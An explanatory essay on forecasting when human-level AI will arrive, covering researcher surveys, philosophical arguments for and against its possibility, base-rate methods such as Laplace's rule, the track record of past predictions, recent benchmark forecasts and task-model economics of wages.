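OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of its older model GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to researchers working about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. The comparison covers roughly the right period, since GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, but it comes from a different company. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

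His two explanations together don't account for METR's main estimate of 1.9. The factors of 1.24 from experimental compute and 1.12 from AI multiply to about 1.4, just below that estimate's confidence interval. This does match the 1.4 that METR found across all developers. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether Anthropic has really accelerated more than the other companies or only appears to have on its own index.

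Google DeepMind caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic on public tests during 2026, even though its published results on research automation look less dramatic than METR's account of Anthropic. Tadepalli takes this as evidence that AI assistance is not now the main driver of progress, because if it were, companies with the best internal models should be pulling away from the rest. Tadepalli admits, however, that DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind.

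### Laboratory and academic researchers

AI researchers were divided over these questions before METR's report. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement. Academics were more likely to see major obstacles that would require new ideas. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the premise that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

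The interviewees offered several explanations for the split. One who had worked at a leading company said people there had watched earlier objections fail one after another. A doctoral student said academics who talk about an intelligence explosion risk looking like cranks. Laboratory researchers mentioned that strong believers often leave academia to join the companies, and more sceptical interviewees pointed out that the companies need to impress investors. The sample can't show how common either view is, because Field and colleagues didn't randomly select the 182 people they invited.

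The arguments about research itself are more useful. Fifteen of the researchers distinguished carrying out experiments from having good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while AI tends to learn what is typical of its data. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the important ones in advance.

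Progress since then supports the laboratory researchers' view of AI's ability to carry out experiments. One of them guessed in 2025 that a 40-hour horizon was about five doublings away, and GPT-6 Astra reached roughly that horizon a little over a year later. There is much less evidence about AI's ability to judge ideas, because tests with checkable answers can't measure how well it chooses research questions that nobody can answer yet.

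## Philosophers' arguments and estimates from base rates

Nearly every forecast so far assumes that people can build human-level AI. Several philosophers have argued that they can't, and if any of these arguments were sound, all the predicted dates would be wrong. Other philosophers think human-level AI is likely in the long run, for reasons that don't depend on how good current models are. One can also estimate a date without any theory of intelligence, using little more than how long researchers have been trying to build human-level AI.

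### A prediction from 1950

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing (1950) predicted that in about 50 years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. Playing the game that well is far easier than meeting the definitions of human-level AI that forecasters use now.

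Turing also checked that the programming was feasible. He guessed that the imitation game needed no more than 10^9 binary digits of storage. He wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day, so he calculated that 60 people could finish in 50 years if they discarded none of their work. He thought it would be quicker to write a simple program resembling a child's mind and then teach it.

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his view, so he spent much of the paper answering nine objections. One was based on telepathy, which he took seriously because he thought the statistical evidence for it was overwhelming. Some critics said that a machine would never do certain things, such as enjoy strawberries or do something really new. Turing replied that people were generalising from the only machines they had seen, which were simple and had little storage. The claim that a machine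 can't do something really new is now hard to defend, because AI has solved open problems in mathematics.

### Skills that nobody can write down as rules

In 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill doesn't consist of following rules. A good driver can't write down everything she does, and any list of instructions would miss some situation. If computers can only follow explicit rules, they can never match her.

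Turing had already answered a similar argument. He agreed that nobody can write rules of conduct for every case, such as a traffic light showing red and green together. But he argued that a person who follows no such rules may still have a body that obeys laws of nature, and that a machine could obey similar laws. He added that failing to find these laws doesn't show that none exist. For example, he had written a small program that answered one 16-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its answers by observing it.

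In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers adds that Dreyfus was objecting to machines that manipulate symbols by rules. Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be another kind of mechanical system, such as a network of simple connected units. Today's leading AI systems are networks of roughly this kind, and they learn from examples instead of programmed rules. Dreyfus therefore had a good argument against the AI methods of 1972, but not against AI in general.

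### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, tried to show that human minds can do something no computer can. They relied on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. In simplified form, the argument runs:

1. A computer that proves mathematical statements works like a formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules.
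2. If such a system is consistent and can handle arithmetic, there is a true statement that it cannot prove.
3. A human mathematician can see that this statement is true.
4. So no computer can match a human mathematician.

The argument is weak because the mathematician knows that the statement is true only if she knows that the system is consistent, and nobody could check that for a system as complicated as a human mind. Turing, who wrote before Lucas, pointed out that nobody had proved that people are free of such limits. He added that a person who finds a question one machine gets wrong has not beaten every machine, since another might answer it correctly.

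People have similar blind spots. One example is the sentence "Anna will never agree with this sentence." If Anna agrees with it, she is wrong. If she never does, it is true and everyone except Anna can say so, but this doesn't make her less intelligent than they are.

Penrose thinks the brain gets its special ability from quantum processes. Chalmers notes that even if Penrose is right, engineers might be able to build such processes into a machine. An AI without this ability could probably still do most people's jobs, because hardly any job involves unprovable statements.

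### Does AI need a perfect model of the brain?

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AI equal to human intelligence is mathematically impossible. Saba (2022), in a review of the book, called their case perhaps the strongest ever made against it. Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo and Landgrebe founded a German AI company. Their main argument has four steps:

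1. The human brain is a complex system, which here means one whose behaviour depends on its whole history and doesn't average out.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do.
4. Nobody can ever make such a model of a complex system.

Smith's colleague William Rapaport objects in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that Landgrebe and Smith show only that no known method can model a complex system well enough. A proof of impossibility would have to rule out every future method. Alan Turing gave such a proof for the halting problem, showing that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof, but say that a solution would take a revolution in mathematics and cite the physicists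 Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought no such revolution was possible.

Rapaport also doubts that AI needs a perfect model. People drive cars and hold conversations without being able to predict exactly what will happen, and a machine only has to perform within the range of human ability.

The claim that engineers must emulate the brain is probably the weakest step in Landgrebe and Smith's argument. Companies have built systems that write software and prove theorems without emulating anyone's brain. Landgrebe and Smith also wrote that nobody could begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. ChatGPT came out a few months after their book, and Rapaport remarks that it arguably does respond this way, though he distinguishes processing language from understanding it.

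### Performance and understanding

That distinction comes up in a famous 1980 argument by the philosopher John Searle. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a book of instructions. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and the man follows the instructions to write good answers in Chinese. Searle concluded that the man understands none of it, and that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either.

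Searle's argument concerns what goes on inside a machine rather than what it can do, since the room already gives good answers. Chalmers sets the argument aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, because machines that act superintelligently would transform the world whether or not they understood anything. Nearly all the forecasts covered so far also define human-level AI by what it can do, so their dates could stay the same even if Searle is right. Brooks's answer to IEEE Spectrum is an exception, since he asked for machines as conscious as people.

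Fisher and Severini blur this difference. They present Searle as holding that intelligence is biological, and infer that on his view technology could never produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. But such an explosion could still happen if a machine can do a designer's work without understanding it.

### A numbered argument for superintelligence

Chalmers wanted to show people who doubt that superintelligence will ever exist exactly what they have to deny. By human-level AI he means AI at least as intelligent as an average person. Superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. In slightly simplified wording, he argues:

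1. Human-level AI will exist within centuries.
2. If it exists, AI more intelligent than any person will exist within decades.
3. If that exists, superintelligence will exist within a few more decades.
4. So superintelligence will exist within centuries.

Each line of Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Defeaters could include wars, accidents, shortages of energy or money, and decisions not to build such systems or to stop others from building them. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. When he raised prevention at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff agreed that the US government wouldn't try it, for fear that another country would build such systems first.

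He gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. One is that the brain seems to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. The other is the argument from blind evolution, which Karnofsky later used to defend Cotra's anchors. The same doubts apply to it here.

To get beyond human level, developers need a method they can keep improving. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. Similarly, emulating a brain more accurately doesn't make the emulation smarter than the original brain. Machine learning looks more promising, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

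The step to superintelligence is the hardest to defend. It assumes that a more intelligent designer can make a proportionately more intelligent successor. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in about 50 generations. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5%, then to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers thinks large gains are more plausible, partly because small differences in ability between people can lead to very different inventions. This argument is suggestive at best. METR's study of Anthropic is more direct evidence, but it covers only a short period at one company.

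In an article on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, another philosopher, Massimo Pigliucci, complained that Chalmers had refused to define his three levels of AI in a talk. The published paper defines them, but the definitions assume that one scale of intelligence applies to people, mice and machines. Chalmers also gives a version of his argument that avoids this assumption. It needs only an ability, such as programming, that helps a system create successors with more of that ability, and a link between that ability and others that people care about.

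Chalmers chose "within centuries" because it was more cautious than the decades that enthusiasts predicted. His argument doesn't produce a date, so his own forecast was a judgement. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, and put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one-half. He thought the main obstacle was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

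### How much technical knowledge can settle

Knowing more about AI might not have helped him much. Fisher and Severini's best example of a disagreement that technical knowledge can't settle is between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's 2005 book. Kurzweil saw exponential growth in the history of technology, while Modis saw the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The two curves look much the same until growth slows. Modis has been wrong too. He predicted in 2005 that internet use would level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has passed 90%.

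This is a good reason to distrust experts' confidence about the year 2100. It matters less for forecasts of the next two or three years, which need only a short extension of recent trends. Fisher and Severini also say that anyone who expects AGI soon must show that technology in general will keep growing exponentially. That isn't necessary, because AI could reach human level even if progress in medicine or energy stayed slow.

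### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all one knows is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and started by assuming that every possible value of that chance was equally likely. The same method can be applied to human-level AI by counting each year of research as a trial and every year so far as a failure.

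After n failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). To find the chance of failing m more times in a row, one multiplies the chances of failure:

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1)

Almost everything cancels, leaving (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success is the rest:

Chance of success within m years = m/(n + m + 1)

AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 the field has gone 70 years without producing human-level AI. If each year counts as one trial, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 22% chance (20/91) of success within the next 20 years, 50% within 71 years (by 2097) and 74% within 200 years.

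The result depends heavily on when one starts counting. The start dates below come from Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, and the chances are for periods starting in 2026.

| Start date | Reason for starting then | Chance within 20 years | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable | 43% | 2053 |
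| 1956 | AI research began | 22% | 2097 |
| 1945 | The first digital computer | 20% | 2108 |
| 1650 | Philosophers began trying to express reasoning in symbols | 5% | 2403 |

Counting trials in months instead of years leaves the 22% unchanged, but counting them in research effort changes it a lot because the number of researchers has grown so fast. If researchers do as much work in the next ten years as in the field's whole history, the rule gives about a 50% chance of success in those ten years. In Davidson's calculation, counting each researcher's year of work as a trial raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 71%. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* similarly argued that if the number of people who think about AI timing grows exponentially, a randomly chosen one probably lives near the end of the wait for AGI.

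### A more realistic starting point

Laplace's rule would have produced very bad forecasts in 1956. It gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years, or 99% within ten years if the trials are monthly rather than yearly. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly, and too much optimism at the start makes later forecasts too optimistic as well.

Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If it is 1/N, and the other settings stay as they are in Laplace's rule, the formula becomes:

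Chance of success within m years = m/(N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. The table counts from 1956 and makes the forecast in 2026.

| Chance in the first year | Within 20 years | Within 200 years | Wait for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 22% | 74% | 71 years |
| 1 in 100 | 11% | 54% | 169 years |
| 1 in 300 | 5% | 35% | 369 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 16% | 1,069 years |

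Davidson preferred 1 in 300, after looking at how often comparable things have happened. He listed 11 major goals that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. He lowered the resulting estimate because the list left out failures. Famous mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. He considered all these comparisons weak, and a reasonable person could choose a number several times higher or lower.

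A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to Davidson's report, called the approach useless because AGI has no clear "first trial". But Davidson doesn't claim that research literally consists of independent trials. One can start from a more natural question, such as how likely a field is to reach a goal like this within 50 years, and use the answer to calculate the chance of success in the first year, in which case the length of a trial hardly matters.

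His final estimate of the chance of AGI was 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. To reach the estimate, he combined trials measured in years, researchers' work and computing power, and gave a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible.

Davidson's approach also shows that the long record of failure proves little. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, then 70 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 370. The failures are weak evidence for the arguments that human-level AI is impossible. Someone who in 1956 gave those arguments a 20% chance of being right should have raised it only to about 23% by 2020.

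### Adding what researchers can see

Davidson compares his forecaster to someone who went into isolation in 1956. Once a year she learns how much time and computing power researchers have put into AI, and whether they have built AGI. She learns nothing about what existing systems, such as chess programs and chatbots, can do. Davidson acknowledges the fair objection that this leaves out the most important evidence. He adds that his method is less useful when people can measure how far they have come and how fast they are progressing, as METR tries to do with time horizons.

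He offers his estimate as a starting point to update with other evidence. The AI of 2021 was clearly far from AGI, which suggested a later date. Assuming that nobody would build AGI by the end of 2025 cut his estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

Suppose a forecaster today starts with a 4.6% probability that AGI arrives by 2036, then considers that AI can finish week-long software tasks. If she thinks this ability is five times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by then as in one where it doesn't, her estimate rises to 19%. A factor of 20 raises it to 49%, and a factor of 100 raises it to 83%. The low starting point still holds her estimate down, but the estimate now depends mostly on how she interprets the evidence, and she can't derive the factor from base rates.

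## How past predictions have fared

Most predicted dates for human-level AI are still in the future. By most definitions it doesn't exist yet, so the dates that have passed were all too early, and none could yet have proved too late. Forecasts of what AI would do within a year or two, such as how well it would score on a test or how much money it would earn, have mostly been too cautious.

### Simon, Minsky and Good

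The best-known failed prediction came from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who said that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within 20 years. Writers usually quote it from a 1965 book, which would make the deadline 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early predictions to read them in context, dates it to 1960, so the deadline may have been 1980.

In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind. But Simon thought machines would be technically able to do even these jobs, and that people would keep them because it made economic sense. His prediction was still wrong, since the machines of 1985 couldn't do most jobs at any price. Simon had also predicted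 in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took 40 years.

In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this and later called the quotation "made up". His denial is believable, because the article has many other mistakes. It calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes a robot as able to explore the moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor. But Minsky did wrongly predict in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

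The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive development in science in about 1978, 16 years away. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, so his expected wait had grown to 24 years.

These famous predictions were much bolder than the answers in the 1972 poll of computer scientists, where the median was 50 years. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three-quarters of the poll's answers still hadn't failed more than four decades later. The 50-year answers came due in 2022, so more than half have now failed. Grace adds that the poll seems to have offered only a few options, so some people who would have said 35 years may have chosen 50.

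Muehlhauser's reading of the history doesn't support the claim, sometimes used to dismiss current forecasts, that experts have always promised human-level AI soon. He found that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed it as a medium-term possibility. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that copy a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. Some researchers had also become very cautious. In 1977 John McCarthy said that human-level AI would take "five to 500 years", so his forecast can't be shown to have been too early until 2477. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* lists this kind of imprecision as one reason it is hard to learn much from old long-range forecasts.

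### A collection of 95 predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for patterns in a larger collection of AI predictions. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of AI, had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year for a 50% chance if the forecaster gave one.

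The predicted dates often differed by 50 years. The most common prediction was that human-level AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions by experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 by non-experts, such as journalists and amateurs (39%). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had shown no sign of knowing more about the date than anyone else.

Research on when experts perform well gives reason to doubt predictions of human-level AI. Experts do best at repetitive tasks where they soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day. Someone who predicts human-level AI is predicting a single event and may die before anyone can check the prediction.

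Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate when the forecaster would die for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) put human-level AI within five years of that date, so the theory looks wrong. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation (−0.017) between forecasters' ages and how far off they predicted human-level AI to be.

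That figure comes from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the collection. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person, and added a few missing ones, leaving 65. It found that people who make public statements give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys, probably because people with something exciting to say are more likely to speak up. The collection is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

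Armstrong and Sotala's most worrying result was that the waiting times in 15 failed predictions had much the same distribution as those in the whole collection. They thought recent predictions therefore probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that this doesn't follow, because predictions with short waiting times fail sooner than those with long ones.

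Armstrong and Sotala found that failed predictions of human-level AI seemed to have the same time horizons as the rest, which suggests that forecasters' habits had changed. If habits never changed, the failed predictions should have shorter horizons, because those predictions come due sooner. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicts human-level AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By 2012, six of the 12 predictions have failed: three 10-year predictions, two 20-year predictions and one 30-year prediction. Half of the failures are 10-year predictions, compared with a third of all 12.

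A direct comparison supports their conclusion better than their own argument does. AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 had similar waiting times, but most were made within 20 years of each other, which left little time for a change to show. Only the six predictions from before 1980 stood out, because all six gave a wait shorter than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance once in 64 times.

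Forecasters who say "about 20 years" in every decade may be ignoring everything that has happened in the meantime, but a sensible forecaster could also keep giving that answer. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 1 in 30 chance of arriving in any given year, and learns nothing that changes this, will always see about a 50% chance of it arriving within 20 years. AI Impacts makes the same point in general terms, and so treats the steady waiting times as only weak evidence that forecasters weren't paying attention.

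### Forecasts of the next year or two

Short-range forecasts are easier to judge because they are usually precise and can be checked soon. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that an early set, from a 2016 survey of AI researchers, did well. The researchers thought AI would probably be writing high-school history essays by 2023, and it was. Only one milestone, beating people at the video game *Angry Birds*, fell outside the range they were 90% sure of. The article is much more critical of the 2022 survey.

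More recent forecasts have tended to be too low. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI's progress on three benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) in mathematics, general academic knowledge and understanding long texts. A forecast by LEAP, the institute's expert panel, also proved too low a few months later. The median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader pointed out that this was five of the 15 problems and that earlier systems had together already solved three, so the improvement was smaller than it looked.

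Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts that 421 people had made for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. This unusually bullish group predicted benchmark scores well but expected AI companies to earn about half of what the companies actually earned, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure for revenue. But even with the right figure, the two- or threefold growth that many assumed would have given at most $19 billion, and the true total was $30 billion.

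The table lists these and other forecasts. RE-Bench is a set of machine learning research problems on which a score of 1 matches a human expert, and FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers.

| What they forecast | Who | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 421 forecasters | 1.1 at the end of 2025 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 421 forecasters | 40% at the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
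| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 421 forecasters | 88% at the end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | *AI 2027* | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Computer security contests (Cybench) | 421 forecasters | 62% at the end of 2025 | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 421 forecasters | 60% at the end of 2025 | 72.6% |
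| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours at the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 421 forecasters | $16 billion at the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
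| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 421 forecasters | 2% at the end of 2025 | about 0.6% |

*AI 2027* is the main exception to the general caution. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They reached this figure by grouping the predictions into categories before averaging. When they averaged the individual predictions instead, the figure was 75%. In July 2026 they raised the 65% estimate to about 75% because of newer data. They were grading their own work, but they published every prediction and its result.

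AI 2027 depicts AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. If events since its publication in April 2025 unfold at 65% of the depicted speed, this transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen between about August 2027 and late 2028. Neither calculation allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, which Lifland and Kokotajlo expected to delay the transition further. The scenario's revenue forecast, however, was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

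Todd compared several groups' forecasts in October 2026 and thought almost everyone had underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. He thought superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, while AI experts had done better but had still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months had tended to take six to 18 months.

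This ranking covers a short period in which progress sped up, so anyone who habitually predicts fast progress would rank high. In a slow period, superforecasters might well have come out ahead, because they built their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions, where expecting little change is often wise.

Todd also examined his own mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would stay on the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the older one, so he often predicted a number halfway between them. The faster trend continued. He had also misjudged how test scores rise. When low scores grow by a steady factor, a rise from 10% to 20% is as likely as a rise from 2% to 4%, but he had expected a score of 10% to be followed by something more like 12%.

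### The mathematics forecast

AI researchers' largest known forecasting error was about mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, their median prediction for when AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Mathematicians had solved one by the time of the survey.

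On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the six. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof by an unreleased AI system that the equations for fluid flow can break down. Whether they can had been an open question for about 90 years. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on it.

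OpenAI set its system to work on all six unsolved Millennium Prize problems on 1 September, and the agents needed about 88 hours to produce the claimed Navier-Stokes solution, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

In October OpenAI released 377 more mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the six problems and probably the most famous in mathematics. He had worked on it for months with Anthropic's model Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), he and a colleague announced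 a stronger result on the Navier–Stokes equations the same day.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how volunteers checked it within a day. They confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code runs without errors and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof.

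The survey respondents had expected to wait almost 30 years, but it took 21 months. Other forecasters did only somewhat better. In 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or helping substantially, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and, Murphy and colleagues report, a 60% chance by 2040. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the progress. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

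A single surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster was careless, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The panel's experts also disagreed a lot with each other, and a quarter of them had given at least a 50% chance by 2030. But the errors on FrontierMath and the programming test were in the same direction as the error in mathematics, so bad luck isn't a very good explanation.

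Armstrong and Sotala had suggested in 2012 why such a date would be hard to predict. They distinguished problems that steady work can solve from problems that need a new insight. People are fairly good at estimating the first kind of project, such as making a video game, because they have seen many like it. Armstrong and Sotala's example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis. They thought its age hinted that it probably wouldn't be solved soon, but recommended much wider margins of error for any such prediction. A forecaster who took that advice would have kept 2054 as a possibility and put much more weight on the next few years.

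### What short-range errors imply for long-range dates

Even if researchers overestimated the wait in mathematics by a factor of about 17, their other forecasts can't be corrected by the same factor. The 2023 survey put HLMI about 23 years away. Dividing that wait by 17 gives a date in early 2025, and HLMI did not arrive then.

Mathematics is a favourable case for AI, because a computer can check a proof but cannot check how well a hospital is run. The date for HLMI also depends on the last task AI masters. Suppose a forecaster in 2024 expected AI to master hospital management in 2045, plumbing in 2050 and research mathematics in 2054, and so to master all three by 2054. When AI masters mathematics in 2026, her date for all three moves only to 2050, unless she decides that the same error affected her forecast for plumbing.

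Researchers seem to reason in this second way, since Grace and colleagues found that the predicted date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier after one year of striking progress. This is partly reasonable. A forecaster who has underestimated progress in programming, mathematics and computer security should suspect that she underestimates progress in general. She has less reason to suspect this about physical work, which none of these tests measures.

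Accurate short-range forecasts are also hard to turn into a date for human-level AI. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* observes that the 421 forecasters were about right on benchmarks and had a median of 2030 for HLMI, which "would naively indicate" that AI is on course for 2030. But those who expected HLMI after 2030 had predicted the benchmarks just as well as those who expected it sooner. This can happen, Epoch AI explains, because two people may expect the same test scores but disagree about how much the scores mean. For example, Lifland expected AGI in about 2031 at the time, while Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, argued that it was decades away. They disagreed mainly about how well benchmarks track progress towards AGI, and another year of test results won't settle that.

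Evidence from outside the tests might be more useful, but so far it is mixed. Forecasters underestimated the revenue of AI companies, which suggests that customers find AI more useful than expected. They correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Both can be true because revenue of $100 billion a year is only about a third of one percent of US economic output.

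People who expected human-level AI early also made the correct forecast about output and jobs, so that forecast isn't evidence that human-level AI will arrive late. In March 2025, for example, Todd thought there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while.

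## Economic models of wages when machines can do all the work

Machines have never been able to do every job, so economists rely on models to study what would happen to wages if they could. Most of these models are versions of the task model, in which production takes many different tasks and firms give each task to people or machines, whichever costs less. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, builds on a version that Joseph Zeira published in 1998.

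The tasks usually complement each other, so more of one is of limited use without more of the rest. A restaurant that can cook ten times as many meals still needs someone to serve them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At 0, extra work on other tasks can't make up for a shortage in one, while at 1 or above, enough extra work can. The models below mostly use values between 0.2 and 0.5.

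### Two effects on wages

Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, 100 workers and 400 machines, and each worker or machine produces one unit of whatever task it works on. At first the machines can't do any of the tasks, so each task gets one worker. Engineers then teach the machines one task after another. The machines spread out evenly over the tasks they can do, and the workers over the rest.

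With an elasticity of 0.5, output per worker is the harmonic mean of the amounts produced, an average that gives the most weight to the smallest numbers. When machines can do 50 tasks, each of those tasks has 8 machines and each remaining task has 2 workers. The harmonic mean of 8 and 2 is 3.2. In a competitive market, workers earn what one more worker would add to output, which in this economy is:

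Wage = (output per worker ÷ workers per remaining task)²

| Tasks machines can do | Workers per remaining task | Output per worker | Wage | Machine owners' income per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 1.54 | 1.51 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 2 | 3.2 | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| 60 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.56 | 1.44 |
| 70 | 3.3 | 4.71 | 1.99 | 2.71 |
| 80 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
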